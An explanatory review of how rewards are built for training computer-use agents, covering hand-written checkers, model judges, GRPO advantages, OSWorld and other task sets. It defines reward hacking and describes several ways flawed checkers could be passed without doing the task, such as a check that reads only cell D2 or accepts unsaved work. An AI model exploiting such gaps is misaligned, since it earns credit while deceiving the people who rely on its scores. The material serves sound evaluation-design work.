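# Rewards for training computer-use agents: hand-written checkers, model judges and generated environments

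## Tasks, environments and rewards in the training of computer-use agents

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates ordinary software through the same interface a person uses. It receives an image of the screen and responds with a click, a key press or typed text, then receives the next image, and so on until it stops. Its task might be to fill in a web form, clean up a spreadsheet or change a system setting. The model is usually a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. A small program turns part of that text into mouse and keyboard events.

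Reinforcement learning is one way to train a computer-use agent. The agent attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. This method has greatly improved models at mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the result. Computer tasks rarely come with such a program, so developers using this method must decide how to score attempts.

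### A spreadsheet task from start to finish

*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a large set of machine-generated training tasks and gives one short task in full. The agent must write a formula, using the spreadsheet function TEXT, that pads employee IDs with leading zeros to five digits. Before the attempt starts, a script creates a workbook and opens it in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc on a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one). Column A holds the raw IDs 42, 7, 1356, 890 and 15, and column B has only a header.

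The agent gets the instruction and a screenshot. In a competent attempt, it might click on cell B2, type `=TEXT(A2,"00000")` and press Enter. The next screenshot would show 00042 in that cell. The agent would then copy the formula down the column, see 00042, 00007, 01356, 00890 and 00015 on the screen, and issue a special action that ends the attempt and declares success.

Most work on these agents uses the same loop. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop software, repeats it until the agent outputs DONE or FAIL or runs out of steps. FAIL is sometimes the right answer, because some tasks are impossible and the benchmark rewards an agent for recognising them. The first OSWorld experiments allowed 15 steps, whereas Wang and colleagues allow 100. OSWorld can give agents a structured text listing of the buttons and menus on screen, but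 *ScaleCUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a training system for these agents, gives them only the picture, and they must specify clicks by coordinates. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, including the screens, the actions and any reasoning the model wrote out.

Once the agent has stopped, a second script presses Ctrl+S in case the agent has not saved, opens the workbook and adds up a score: 0.4 for a correct formula in B2, up to 0.3 for the formulas in the four cells below, and up to 0.3 if each formula refers to the right cell in column A. The attempt above scores 1.0.

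### What a training task consists of

Wang and colleagues write a training task as a triple (t, s, r), where t is the instruction, s is a starting state of the software that a program can reproduce exactly, and r is a reward function that maps the state the agent leaves behind to a number between 0 and 1. In the spreadsheet example, t is the sentence about employee IDs, s is the half-empty workbook open on a fresh virtual machine, and r is the scoring script.

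The environment is the running software together with the means of resetting it. Resetting matters because reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task. If the first attempt fills column B of a spreadsheet and nobody clears it, the second attempt has nothing left to do. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* says half-trained agents should be kept off the live web because they click at random, delete data and may buy $5,000 items. Live sites also change, so a trajectory that was once correct can become a misleading example.

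A mathematics task needs only a problem statement and an answer, and scoring an attempt mostly means comparing two answers. A coding task needs a repository in which code can run, but the repository's unit tests (short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should) can serve directly as the reward. Lv and colleagues point out that a computer task naturally consists of a live environment and an instruction, with no built-in way to score the result. Somebody has to create a reward r that fits t and s. If the instruction mentions a column that the workbook lacks, or the script opens the wrong file, the triple is useless for training even though each part runs without an error.

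### How a group of attempts becomes a training signal

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The older practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores a model's output with a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict what people prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function that gives a fixed positive reward if the output is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. Computer-use work often allows partial credit as well, as the spreadsheet script does.

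Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came from the DeepSeekMath project, is a common algorithm for RLVR. Lv and colleagues use it, and Wang and colleagues use a closely related algorithm.

1. Reset the environment and let the agent attempt the task, then do this again until there is a group of, say, eight attempts. The model picks its actions with some randomness, so the attempts differ.
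2. Run the reward function on each end state. This gives the rewards r_1 to r_8.
3. Turn each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse that attempt did than the rest of its group: A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Adjust the model so that the actions in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and those in attempts with a negative advantage become less probable. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from changing these probabilities.

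Lv and colleagues gave a partly trained agent the task of saving every blog article open in Chrome as a PDF, in a given folder, under the article's title. They ran the task eight times in each of several configurations, which differed in how many recent screenshots the agent kept in view. With three screenshots, the agent succeeded in five of the eight runs.

Suppose those eight runs were a training group with rewards of 1 and 0. The mean is 5/8 = 0.625. The standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), or about 0.484. Each success then has an advantage of (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = +0.77, and each failure has (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 = −1.29. The five positive numbers and the three negative ones cancel exactly, as they always do. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight inside the standard deviation, which gives +0.72 and −1.21. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on this family of algorithms, warns that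 the estimate depends on the convention.)

When the agent could see five screenshots, it succeeded in seven of eight attempts. The same calculation gives each success an advantage of only +0.38 and the one failure an advantage of −2.65. An attempt's advantage therefore depends on the rewards of the other attempts in its group as well as its own, so scoring one attempt wrongly changes the advantages of the whole group.

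With a single screenshot in view, the agent failed all eight times. Every reward therefore equals the mean, every numerator is zero, and the group contributes nothing to learning. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The agent did go through the saving procedure, but it left Chrome's default filenames in place. Partial credit would not have helped if all eight attempts had earned the same partial score, because only differences within the group count. Eight successes would contribute nothing for the same reason.

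How often all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail depends on how hard the task is for the agent at that moment. If the agent succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1% when p is 0.5, about 6% when p is 0.3 or 0.7, and 43% when p is 0.1 or 0.9. This is why Amazon AGI Lab recommends concentrating on tasks with a success rate of roughly 30 to 70%, and why Lv and colleagues discard tasks outside a band such as 10 to 90% before training begins. Groups with identical results waste a lot of compute, because each attempt takes dozens of steps on its own virtual machine. Wang and colleagues spent about 23,000 GPU-hours on one full training run of their smaller model, most of it on generating attempts.

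When almost all attempts in a group succeed or almost all fail, dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages, as the −2.65 above shows. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, lists this among the biases of GRPO. Wang and colleagues include the division in their formula but left it out of their runs because, they say, it amplifies noise in such groups.

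The method also gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. If the agent takes nineteen sensible actions and then saves to the wrong folder, training makes all twenty less likely. Amazon AGI Lab warns that this can suppress useful habits, such as finding the right menu, and suggests partial credit for milestones as one remedy.

### Why recordings cannot stand in for rewards

Computer-use agents can also be trained on imitation data, which is plentiful and consists of recordings of tasks carried out by a person or a stronger model. The model learns to predict the recorded action at each step. These datasets cover many applications, but Wang and colleagues call them unusable for reinforcement learning because they contain trajectories to copy and no outcome reward.

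Reinforcement learning, however, needs a score for attempts that nobody has seen before. Suppose the recording for the spreadsheet task shows someone dragging the formula down the column, and the agent instead types it five times. An action-by-action comparison with the recording would mark the agent's attempt wrong from the second cell on, even though the resulting workbook is identical. Xie and colleagues object that earlier benchmarks that had demonstrations but no running software assume a single solution and penalise correct alternatives.

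Someone could keep only the last state of the recording as a golden state, which shows how the environment should look once the task is complete. A golden state is useful, but comparing new attempts with it still requires writing a reward function that specifies which differences matter, presumably the formula in B2 but not the position of the cursor.

Developers still often use imitation data at the start of training, because a model that never succeeds produces only groups of attempts with identical scores. Wang and colleagues first trained their model on 3,578 trajectories from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They collected these by running Claude on their own tasks and keeping only the attempts that the reward function scored as complete, which was about half. A working reward function can therefore be used to produce imitation data, but developers who start with only recordings still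 have to build a reward function.

### Checkers, judges and their errors

A reward for a computer task can come from a checker or a model judge. A checker is a program that inspects the environment after the attempt and returns a reward, such as a script that opens a workbook. Papers also call it a verifier or an evaluation function, and Lv and colleagues call theirs a judge function, although it is plain Python code. A model judge is a language model or vision-language model that reads the trajectory, or part of it such as the last screenshot, and decides whether the agent did the task.

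Reward fidelity is how closely the reward matches whether the agent did the task. Fidelity falls when the checker or judge scores a failed attempt as a success (a false positive, or false success) or a successful attempt as a failure (a false negative). Coverage is the range of applications and kinds of task for which a reward is available.

Papers in this field often describe checkers as giving "deterministic" rewards, which means only that the same end state always gets the same reward. A deterministic reward can still be wrong every time, as the spreadsheet script shows. The script awards the points for B2 if the cell's text begins with `=TEXT(`, contains five zeros in a row and mentions A2. Six zeros also meet this condition, so an agent that enters `=TEXT(A2,"000000")` and copies it down gets the full 1.0, even though the sheet displays 000042 and four more IDs of the wrong length. A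 column of formulas like `=IF(A2="","",TEXT(A2,"00000"))` scores only 0.3 because they begin with `=IF(`, although they produce the right IDs and leave blank rows blank, which a careful person might well prefer. The script also never reads the values in column A, so an agent that overwrote the raw IDs would lose no points.

A model judge given the final screenshot might well detect the sixth digit. It would have more trouble telling whether the cells hold formulas or text the agent typed in, because a spreadsheet cell displays a formula's result, not the formula itself. It might also give a different verdict if run again on the same screenshot.

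A checker written for one task can score it very accurately but covers little else, while a model judge can score almost any task, though less reliably. Developers have responded to this trade-off in four ways. Some write checkers by hand and accept a narrow range of software, some rely on model judges, some use coding models to generate environments together with their checkers, and some combine program checks with judges.

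## Why a deterministic reward is hard to obtain for a computer task

The tests that developers write for desktop software check whether a spreadsheet program can add up a column. They don't check whether a particular user's budget is right, because nothing in the program records what that user wanted.

A deterministic reward is easier to obtain for programming tasks because some of the tests often already exist. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes 1,000 tasks in which an agent must change a real code repository, and two groups of hidden tests grade the result. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass after the requested change. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the change, so they catch an agent that breaks something else. An expert has to write the fail-to-pass tests for each task, but many of the pass-to-pass tests come from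 the repository's developers. The author of a spreadsheet task has no existing tests to use, and must write both the check that the agent did the work and any check that it did no damage.

### Reading state that the screen does not show

One OSWorld task asks the agent to delete any cookies that Amazon has saved. Cookies are small records that websites leave in the browser, and the browser window looks the same with or without them. Xie and colleagues' checker therefore fetches the browser's cookie data and looks for entries from amazon.com.

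Other mistakes appear on the screen but are easy to miss. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,000 machine-generated tasks in 33 desktop applications, shows a spreadsheet task that required the words "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent cells. The agent typed "alpha beta" into one cell. The sheet looks about right in a screenshot, but a program that reads the workbook can check which cell contains each word.

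To read such things, a checker needs some way into the application. Wei and colleagues list six channels, and each has blind spots.

| Channel | What a checker can read through it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Browser debugging protocol, an interface that browsers offer to developers | Open tabs, page contents, cookies | What the website's server has recorded |
| UNO, the programming interface of LibreOffice | Cells, formulas and formatting in the open document, including unsaved changes | The file on disk, and everything once LibreOffice is closed |
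| D-Bus, a system through which Linux programs exchange messages | Whatever the developers exposed, such as the track a media player is playing | Whatever they did not expose |
| SQLite profile databases, where many programs keep settings and records | Bookmarks, history, tags, library entries | Changes still in memory, and data that a new version keeps elsewhere |
| Accessibility tree, the listing of screen elements that screen readers use | Labels, buttons and text fields on display | Drawings without labels, data in closed panels |
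| Saved files, which the checker parses itself | Exact contents, formulas, metadata | Unsaved work, and how the page looks when displayed |

Often a checker can verify the result through only one channel. In another OSWorld task, the agent adds recipients to an unsent draft email. The checker searches the accessibility tree of the mail program Thunderbird for the right addresses in the "To" field. It finds that field by the internal names of Thunderbird's toolbar and labels, so an update that renamed them could make the checker reject every correct attempt.

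Wei and colleagues ran into this sort of problem with darktable, a program for managing photographs. An agent had to import three images, create a tag, attach it to all three and give each a star rating. It did so in 53 steps, but the checker failed it on four of the ten criteria, all concerning the tag. The checker looked for the tag in library.db, but darktable kept its tag definitions in data.db. The query returned an error because the table was missing, and the checker counted the error as a failure by the agent. The reward in OpenComputer is the share of checks passed, so this perfect attempt scored 0.6, as would any repeat of it.

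Task designers must decide whether the agent has to save its own work. Where saving matters, Wei and colleagues' software tries to save the document before checking it, as the employee-ID script does. But one of their spreadsheet tasks ends with an instruction to save the workbook, and its checker looks for a saved workbook, among other things. If the software has just saved the file, an agent that forgot to save it will presumably pass that part of the check.

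Even a checker that read the end state perfectly would miss how the agent reached it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their checkers cannot distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of actions that ends in the same state.

### More than one right answer

Users reported about 300 problems with OSWorld after its release. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the maintainers' account of these problems, gives many examples of tasks with several correct results. In one task, the agent must join two CSV files, but the instruction doesn't specify what to do with the second file's header row. In another, it must double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. An agent that selects both paragraphs at once also changes the empty line, while an agent that selects them one at a time does not. A checker that compares the document with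 a single golden state has to reject one of these agents, although both followed the instruction.

The maintainers also found checkers that, like the employee-ID script, penalised spreadsheet formulas equivalent to the expected ones. Some tasks they had marked as impossible turned out to be possible. For example, VS Code, a code editor, has no built-in option for a certain change to its background, but models found an extension that could do it.

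Task writers can add acceptable results to the checker as they discover them, as XLANG Lab did for some tasks, or narrow the instruction until only one result is right. Amazon AGI Lab calls "Buy a shirt" a poor task because it is vague, and recommends "Buy the cheapest blue cotton shirt available in size M" instead. That task requires the agent to search, filter and compare, and has only one answer unless there is a tie. But real users say things like "buy a shirt", so a training set of tightly specified tasks leaves out part of what the agent will have to do.

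Some requirements are hard to check with a program because they are visual. If the instruction asks for a purple background, whoever writes the checker has to decide which colour values count as purple, and a light or dark shade near the boundary could reasonably go either way. In the diagram editor Draw.io, Wei and colleagues could check that the right boxes and arrows existed, but found it hard to establish by program whether an arrow visibly connected two particular boxes. They found 17 generated tasks with at least one criterion that a program could not fully check, and left them out of the benchmark. That number is small next to 1,000, but their pipeline also filters tasks by whether a program can inspect the result, so it is weak evidence of how common such criteria are in everyday work. For example, a request to make a slide deck look more professional would be very unlikely to pass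 the filter.

### Live websites

Wang and colleagues rule out real websites for reinforcement learning because they require logins, limit traffic and hold state that no outside program can set, inspect or reset. XLANG Lab ran into such problems with OSWorld, where some tasks use live sites. Google and several shopping sites identified the agents as bots and blocked them or showed them CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out). NBA.com refused connections from some locations. The site speedtest.net removed an export button that one task depended on, and tasks about reservations expired when their dates passed. A checker for such a task can become wrong even if nobody changes it. In training, if a site blocks three of eight attempts, those three get a reward of 0 for reasons unrelated to what the agent did.

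On a live site, the record that shows whether a task succeeded is usually in the company's own database, which the checker cannot query. A confirmation page is good evidence that an order went through, but the checker cannot look up the order itself. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a report on training environments for these agents, lists tasks that live sites cannot supply: those behind a login, those that change stored data, and those that require the agent to take an irreversible action correctly. If a training group included eight attempts at booking a flight, the agent could book up to eight real flights.

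Mock applications avoid these problems because their developers control the database and can reset it. But the agent then trains on a substitute for the software it is meant to learn. Wang and colleagues note that their mocks leave out login procedures, outside services, network delays and rare server faults.

Desktop software is easier to reset because every attempt can start from the same copy of a virtual machine, but each copy uses a lot of disk space and memory and takes time to start. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured 31 GB of disk space, 3.8 GB of memory and a 29-second start for one OSWorld machine. Rebuilding the same desktop in a container, which shares its host's operating system core, reduced these figures to 6.8 GB, 0.6 GB and 21 seconds. Across 13 models, scores on the two versions differed by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

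### Keeping the instruction, the starting state and the checker in step

Even a sound checker gives wrong rewards if the task did not start as its author intended. One OSWorld instruction tells the agent to copy a screenshot from the desktop "to where my cursor is located". The setup script positioned the cursor by pressing the down arrow eight times, a hundredth of a second apart, which should have moved it from the first line of the document to the ninth. This worked only if the word processor, LibreOffice Writer, had finished loading. On a slow machine the key presses could come too early, and the checker would then have treated the image as misplaced even if the agent had correctly pasted it at the cursor.

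Wording can also cause disagreements. In the image editor GIMP, resizing an image and resizing a layer are different operations, so an instruction that confuses them does not match a checker that measures only one. XLANG Lab also mentions a request to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where it is unavailable. An agent might report the task as done or as impossible, and the task's author must decide beforehand which answer earns the reward.

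### One spreadsheet task, two checkers

A sales commission task from Wei and colleagues, simplified here, shows how these problems combine. The setup script copies the workbook commissions.xlsx to a fresh virtual machine, opens it in LibreOffice Calc and waits for it to load. The sheet "Sales" lists 20 people in rows 2 to 21, with their monthly sales in column C. The instruction is: "In D2:D21, calculate each person's commission rate: 10% for sales above 20,000, 8% for sales from 10,000 to 20,000, and 5% below that. The rates must update when the sales change. Save the workbook."

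Suppose that the author, in a hurry, writes this checker:

```
book = the document open in Calc, read through UNO
if there is no open document: return 0
if the formula in D2 is "=IF(C2>20000,10%,IF(C2>=10000,8%,5%))":
    return 1
return 0
```

It would score each of these four attempts wrongly.

1. The agent enters the expected formula in D2 and stops. Nineteen people have no rate, but the checker looks only at D2 and returns 1.
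2. The agent fills all twenty cells correctly and never saves. The file on disk has not changed, but UNO reads the open document, so the reward is 1.
3. The agent starts from the lowest band, with `=IF(C2<10000,5%,IF(C2<=20000,8%,10%))`, copies this down and saves. It gives the same rate for any sales figure, but the text differs, so the reward is 0.
4. The agent uses the expected formula, copies it down, saves and closes Calc. There is no open document for the checker to read, and the reward is 0.

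If these four formed a training group, the two failures would get an advantage of +1 and the two successes −1, when the signs should be reversed.

A better checker reads the saved file and tests what the formulas do, whatever their wording:

```
rate(x) = 10% if x > 20000, 8% if 10000 <= x <= 20000, otherwise 5%

book = commissions.xlsx as it is on disk, without saving first
if A1:C21 differs from the original workbook: return 0
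for sales in [the original figures, all 9999, all 10000,
              all 20000, all 20001]:
    put sales into C2:C21 of a scratch copy and recalculate
    if any cell in D2:D21 differs from rate(its sales figure)
       by more than 0.0001: return 0
return 1
```

This gives 0 to the first two attempts and 1 to the other two. Rates typed in by hand fail the test without a separate rule against them, because a typed number stays the same when the sales change. The comparison with the original workbook detects whether the agent damaged the names or sales figures.

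The new checker is harder to write and to run, though. A program that only parses files cannot recalculate formulas, so the checker has to start its own spreadsheet program. Its scores can also be wrong or hard to justify. A formula that pays 8% on anything above 9,999 passes all the artificial tests, although it is wrong for sales of 9,999.50. An agent that deleted another sheet in the workbook would get full marks. An agent that sorted the rows before adding correct formulas gets no marks, which the instruction does not clearly justify. The author could deal with each of these problems, but would have to anticipate them.

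### What tasks cost to write

OSWorld gives the best-documented figures for work of this kind. Nine computer science students, all co-authors, spent about 1,800 hours over more than three months on its 369 tasks, or almost five hours per task. Designing a starting state took about an hour and designing the evaluation about two. The students could reuse only some of this work, because the tasks needed 302 different starting states and 134 evaluation functions. Two authors who had not written a given task then attempted it, and the team spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before release.

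Tasks that span several applications take much more time. Xie and colleagues spent 650 hours on 268 single-application tasks and 750 hours on 101 multi-application tasks, or roughly 2.4 and 7.4 hours per task, not counting double-checking.

At OSWorld's average time per task, a training set of 32,000 tasks would take about 156,000 hours to build, or 78 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. This estimate may be too low, given the 300 problems found after release. XLANG Lab concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined."

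AI companies also buy environments. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an imitation of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them to train its ChatGPT agent. One site can host many tasks, so the price per task may be far lower. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion within a year on reinforcement learning environments of all kinds, as cited by Barber and Denain in a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI.

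Coding models have made imitations much cheaper. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 244 websites automatically. For the 84 sites with cost records, model calls cost an average of $2.63 per site, a lower bound that excludes some calls and all system overhead. This figure is not comparable with the $20,000, because a cheap copy may do less. The pipeline has access only to what a browser can observe, so it has to reconstruct the servers' behaviour from that. On five sites that another project had copied with human help, the automatic versions looked more like the originals but covered 75% of the tested functions, against 80% for the human-assisted ones.

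### How many training tasks there are

Wang and colleagues compared their training set, CUA-Gym, with five others in a May 2026 table. CUA-Gym is the largest of the six.

| Training set | Platform | Tasks | Environments | Reward | Openly released |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| GUI-Genesis | Mobile | 969 | 1 | Program | No |
| WebArena-Infinity | Web | 1,260 | 10 | Program | Yes |
| InfiniteWeb | Web | 600 | not given | Program | Promised |
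| UltraCUA | Desktop | 17,000 | 9 | Program | Promised |
| Gym-Anything | Desktop | 7,277 | 193 | Model judge | Yes |
| CUA-Gym | Desktop and web | 32,112 | 110 | Program | Yes |

Besides CUA-Gym, only one task set was both open and scored by a program, and it had 1,260 tasks. The set with the most environments used a model judge. UltraCUA had 17,000 program-checked tasks, but they covered only nine environments.

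More recently, Lv and colleagues generated over 24,000 tasks with checkers for ScaleCUA, although they describe only about 3,000 as high-quality tasks for reinforcement learning. WebAnything has 12,984 tasks, with checkers that score the final answer or the end state. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoftwareGym*, generated 182 new desktop applications because they consider existing ones too costly to turn into reproducible environments in large numbers. So far, the WebAnything and SoftwareGym papers use these tasks and applications only for imitation training.

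Other researchers can readily run fewer tasks than the published totals. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues brought several task sets onto one platform, which runs 20,289 tasks from ScaleCUA, 10,910 from CUA-Gym, 2,479 from Gym-Anything (in 41 applications) and 2,429 derived from OSWorld. The CUA-Gym figure is about a third of the published total and close to the 10,858 tasks that Wang and colleagues used for their own training. The platform also includes 292,092 tasks from WebGym, but these use real websites, where a checker cannot read the server's records, so WebGym's size does not show that deterministic rewards are plentiful.

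Wang and colleagues say that task sets for computer use have been orders of magnitude smaller than those for mathematics, software engineering and terminal work, in which an agent types commands instead of using a graphical interface. This no longer holds for terminal work. *SETA* (2026) presented just over 4,500 terminal environments in July as the largest open set of its kind, and in September *T1* (2026) listed three sets of 14,601, 15,000 and 37,484 tasks. The largest of these is only slightly bigger than CUA-Gym. Software engineering seems to be further ahead, since Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 project, SWE-Universe, whose subtitle refers to scaling verifiable environments "to millions".

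Some researchers still train on benchmark tasks. *ComputerSD* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to learn from feedback while they work, trained on 222 tasks from the repaired version of OSWorld. It held out 139 others, which involved Chrome or multiple applications, to test whether the skills carried over.

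## The case for checkers written by hand

Supporters of hand-written checkers think a person who understands a computer task should decide what counts as completing it. Suppose the agent has to find the shortest walking route through several places. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduces a longer and harder successor to OSWorld, points out that a checker that tests only the waypoints would also accept a driving route. A person who knows why someone would ask for a walking route can make the checker require one.

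The OSWorld 2.0 team also tried having a language model propose tasks. It produced ideas quickly, but the input files were unrealistic and the workflows strung together unrelated operations. The designs also overlooked other valid solutions, which made reward hacking (behaviour that earns reward without doing what the task asked) more likely. The team kept using the model for ideas, but trained annotators produced about 90% of the final tasks. The team reported its own judgement rather than a measured comparison, and short tasks may be easier to generate than the long ones it wanted.

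A hand-written checker reads exact state, such as a cell's formula or a stored cookie. Anyone with the code can run it again on the same end state, get the same score and find the line that produced it. Users could report faults in OSWorld partly because its scripts were public, and the maintainers could then fix a script and rescore everyone. A model judge's wrong verdict can't be traced to a line of code and fixed in this way. Running a checker also costs almost nothing, so most of the expense comes before training starts.

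### How OSWorld runs one task

One OSWorld task gives the agent a spreadsheet with a column headed "Names with duplicates". The agent must copy each distinct name into a second column, "Unique Names", in the original order. A configuration file controls the whole run. Simplified, and with invented file names, it might look like this:

```
snapshot:         Ubuntu desktop with LibreOffice installed
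setup:            download names.xlsx, open it in Calc
instruction:      list each name once, in the original order
post-processing:  bring Calc to the front, save the file
result:           names.xlsx, from the virtual machine
expected:         names_gold.xlsx, from the cloud
evaluation:       compare the two tables
```

The run then has five stages.

1. OSWorld starts a virtual machine and restores a snapshot, which is a stored copy of the machine's complete state. Tasks share snapshots because a separate one for each task would take up gigabytes.
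2. The setup commands copy the workbook to the machine and open it. Xie and colleagues wanted tasks to begin in the middle of somebody's work, so some setups also resize windows or turn to page five of a presentation.
3. The agent works on the task. Each action is a line of Python code that moves the mouse or presses keys, and OSWorld executes it inside the virtual machine.
4. When the agent stops, post-processing commands prepare the machine for inspection, for example by saving a file or reopening an application.
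5. A "getter" function fetches whatever the check needs, here the agent's workbook and a golden state. An evaluation function compares them and returns a score between 0 and 1.

Task writers can reuse getters and evaluation functions with different parameters, but each application needs its own method for reading its data. For the code editor VS Code, Xie and colleagues wrote an extension that lets the checker read the editor's internal settings. For the mail program Thunderbird, they used an open-source tool that decrypts stored account details. Some correct answers change over time, such as a researcher's citation count, so the getter looks up the current value on the web during scoring.

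### Templates in WebArena and AndroidWorld

WebArena, an older benchmark that uses reproducible copies of everyday websites, checks some tasks by comparing the agent's answer with a reference answer. For tasks that change something on a site, its checkers inspect the resulting page or the site's database. AndroidWorld runs on an emulated phone and checks the state of the device.

Both benchmarks create tasks from templates. A phone template might read "Add a contact called {name} with the number {number}". Each run fills in different values, and the checker looks for those values in the phone's contacts. Writing one template therefore produces many tasks, and an agent cannot earn the reward by memorising one name. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes OSWorld, by contrast, as a static set in which every task has one starting state, one goal and one script.

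Templates make task counts a poor guide to coverage, though. Xie and colleagues compared several benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Templates | Evaluation functions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WebShop | 12,000 | 1 | 1 |
| WorkArena | 23,000 | 29 | 7 |
| WebArena | 812 | 241 | 5 |
| OSWorld | 369 | none | 134 |

WorkArena's 23,000 tasks are variations on 29 kinds of task. The variations help in training because the agent has to read the instruction each time, but somebody still has to write a new template, and often a new checker, for each new kind of work. Filling a template with new values doesn't necessarily make the task harder. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), specialised agents have already reached a "saturation point" on AndroidWorld's simpler single-app tasks.

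### Training directly on hand-built tasks

In *ARPO*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with OSWorld's own checkers as the reward. They started from UI-TARS-1.5, an open computer-use model with 7 billion parameters, and ran it 16 times on every OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on only 128 of the 369 tasks, so they trained on those and left out the other 65%. They went through the 128 tasks 15 times, with a group of eight attempts per task each time, for a total of 15,360 attempts to score. A program can score these with very little compute. Each attempt could last 15 steps, so a model judge given whole trajectories would have had to process up to about 230,000 screenshots.

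Lu and colleagues added a store of past successes to GRPO. If all eight attempts at a task fail, the algorithm replaces one with an earlier success at the same task, so that the rewards differ. Plain GRPO raised the agent's OSWorld score from 23.5% to 26.0%, and the version with stored successes raised it to 29.9%. When they instead used the checkers only to select successful attempts for the model to imitate, the score fell from 23.5% to 21.8%.

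However, the OSWorld score includes the 128 tasks the agent trained on. A gain of 6.4 percentage points is about 24 of the 369 tasks, and all 24 could be among those 128. Lu and colleagues ran a second experiment that separates trained from untrained tasks, training on 32 of the 128 and also testing on the other 96.

| Agent | 32 training tasks | 96 held-out tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 43.8% | 55.2% |
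| After GRPO | 68.8% | 52.1% |
| After GRPO with stored successes | 81.3% | 56.3% |

The better method's gain is equivalent to 12 more successes out of 32 on the training tasks, but only one more out of 96 on the held-out tasks, which could easily be chance. The agent did learn on the tasks it practised. When asked to turn the 2 in "H2O" into a subscript, it clicked the superscript button by mistake, noticed, pressed Ctrl+Z and started again. Its success rate on that task rose from 25% to 62.5%. But this experiment gives almost no evidence that such habits carry over to other tasks. Thirty-two tasks is a very small training set, and Lu and colleagues say that strong generalisation needs a wider range of tasks.

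For *ComputerRL*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected their own tasks and evaluation functions by hand and expanded the set to about 8,000. Several commercial models attempted these tasks, and the checkers selected the successful attempts, which provided more than 180,000 steps for imitation. They then ran reinforcement learning on a subset of the human-annotated tasks. Progress stalled after a few hundred training steps because the agent's attempts became too similar to one another. It resumed when they alternated reinforcement learning with imitation of the agent's own earlier successes.

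The resulting 9-billion-parameter agent scored 48.9% on OSWorld and 48.0% on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version. Lai and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with a 66% improvement in performance. Their result is much better than Lu's, but the two are hard to compare because Lai's agent could call functions built for each application as well as click, and it had far more imitation data to start from.

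In a third project, DART-GUI, Li, Hu and colleagues tried to reduce wasted attempts (*Efficient Multi-turn RL for GUI Agents*, 2025). They collected successes on difficult tasks before training, and varied the number and length of attempts with each task's difficulty. They also let the environments, the agent and the training process run without waiting for one another, which raised the use of the environments 5.5-fold. Their 7-billion-parameter model scores 40.5% on OSWorld-Verified with a 30-step limit, according to a copy of the official results kept by Yutori, a company that makes such agents (*OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, 2026). UI-TARS-1.5, which is the same size, scores between 24.5% and 27.4% there, depending on the step limit.

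So hand-written rewards do work in training, but it is unclear how far the learning extends beyond the tasks and programs in the pool. Lu and colleagues and the ComputerSD project each split a single benchmark between training and testing. This tests whether an agent can do other tasks from the same writers on the same desktop, but gives little evidence about how it would handle unfamiliar software.

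### What a few hundred tasks leave out

OSWorld covers eight main applications, plus basic tools such as the terminal and file manager. It has 47 single-application tasks for the spreadsheet program and 15 for Thunderbird. Xie and colleagues chose open-source Linux software largely because it is free to distribute and easier to inspect. By their figures, Linux ran on 3.1% of desktop computers in 2023 and Windows on 69.5%, but they adapted only 43 tasks to Windows and none to macOS, whose licence restricts where it can run. An agent trained on these tasks gets no reward for learning accounting software or a hospital's booking system, however good the checkers are.

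Difficulty shrinks the useful pool further. Lu and colleagues discarded 241 tasks for this reason and kept 128. When they trained on the full set instead, rewards within a group varied less and the agent improved more slowly. Lv and colleagues keep a running average of the agent's success rate on each task during training and send more attempts to tasks at the edge of its ability. This saves compute but requires a large supply of tasks, because tasks drop out as the agent masters them.

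### Scores on OSWorld-Verified

The best agent in the original OSWorld paper completed 12.2% of the tasks. By 7 August 2026, the top score on the official leaderboard was 90.2%, according to Yutori. It was held by Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a framework that organises one or more models into a workflow and can also act by writing code. The best single model working only through the screen was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 86.0%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 83.4%. Holo3-35B-A3B, a specialised model from H Company, scored 80.4%.

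Small differences between these scores mean little, because most entries come from a single run. The score also depends heavily on the step limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps and 62.9% with 100. Xie and colleagues let entrants leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, so a score may cover either 361 or 369 tasks.

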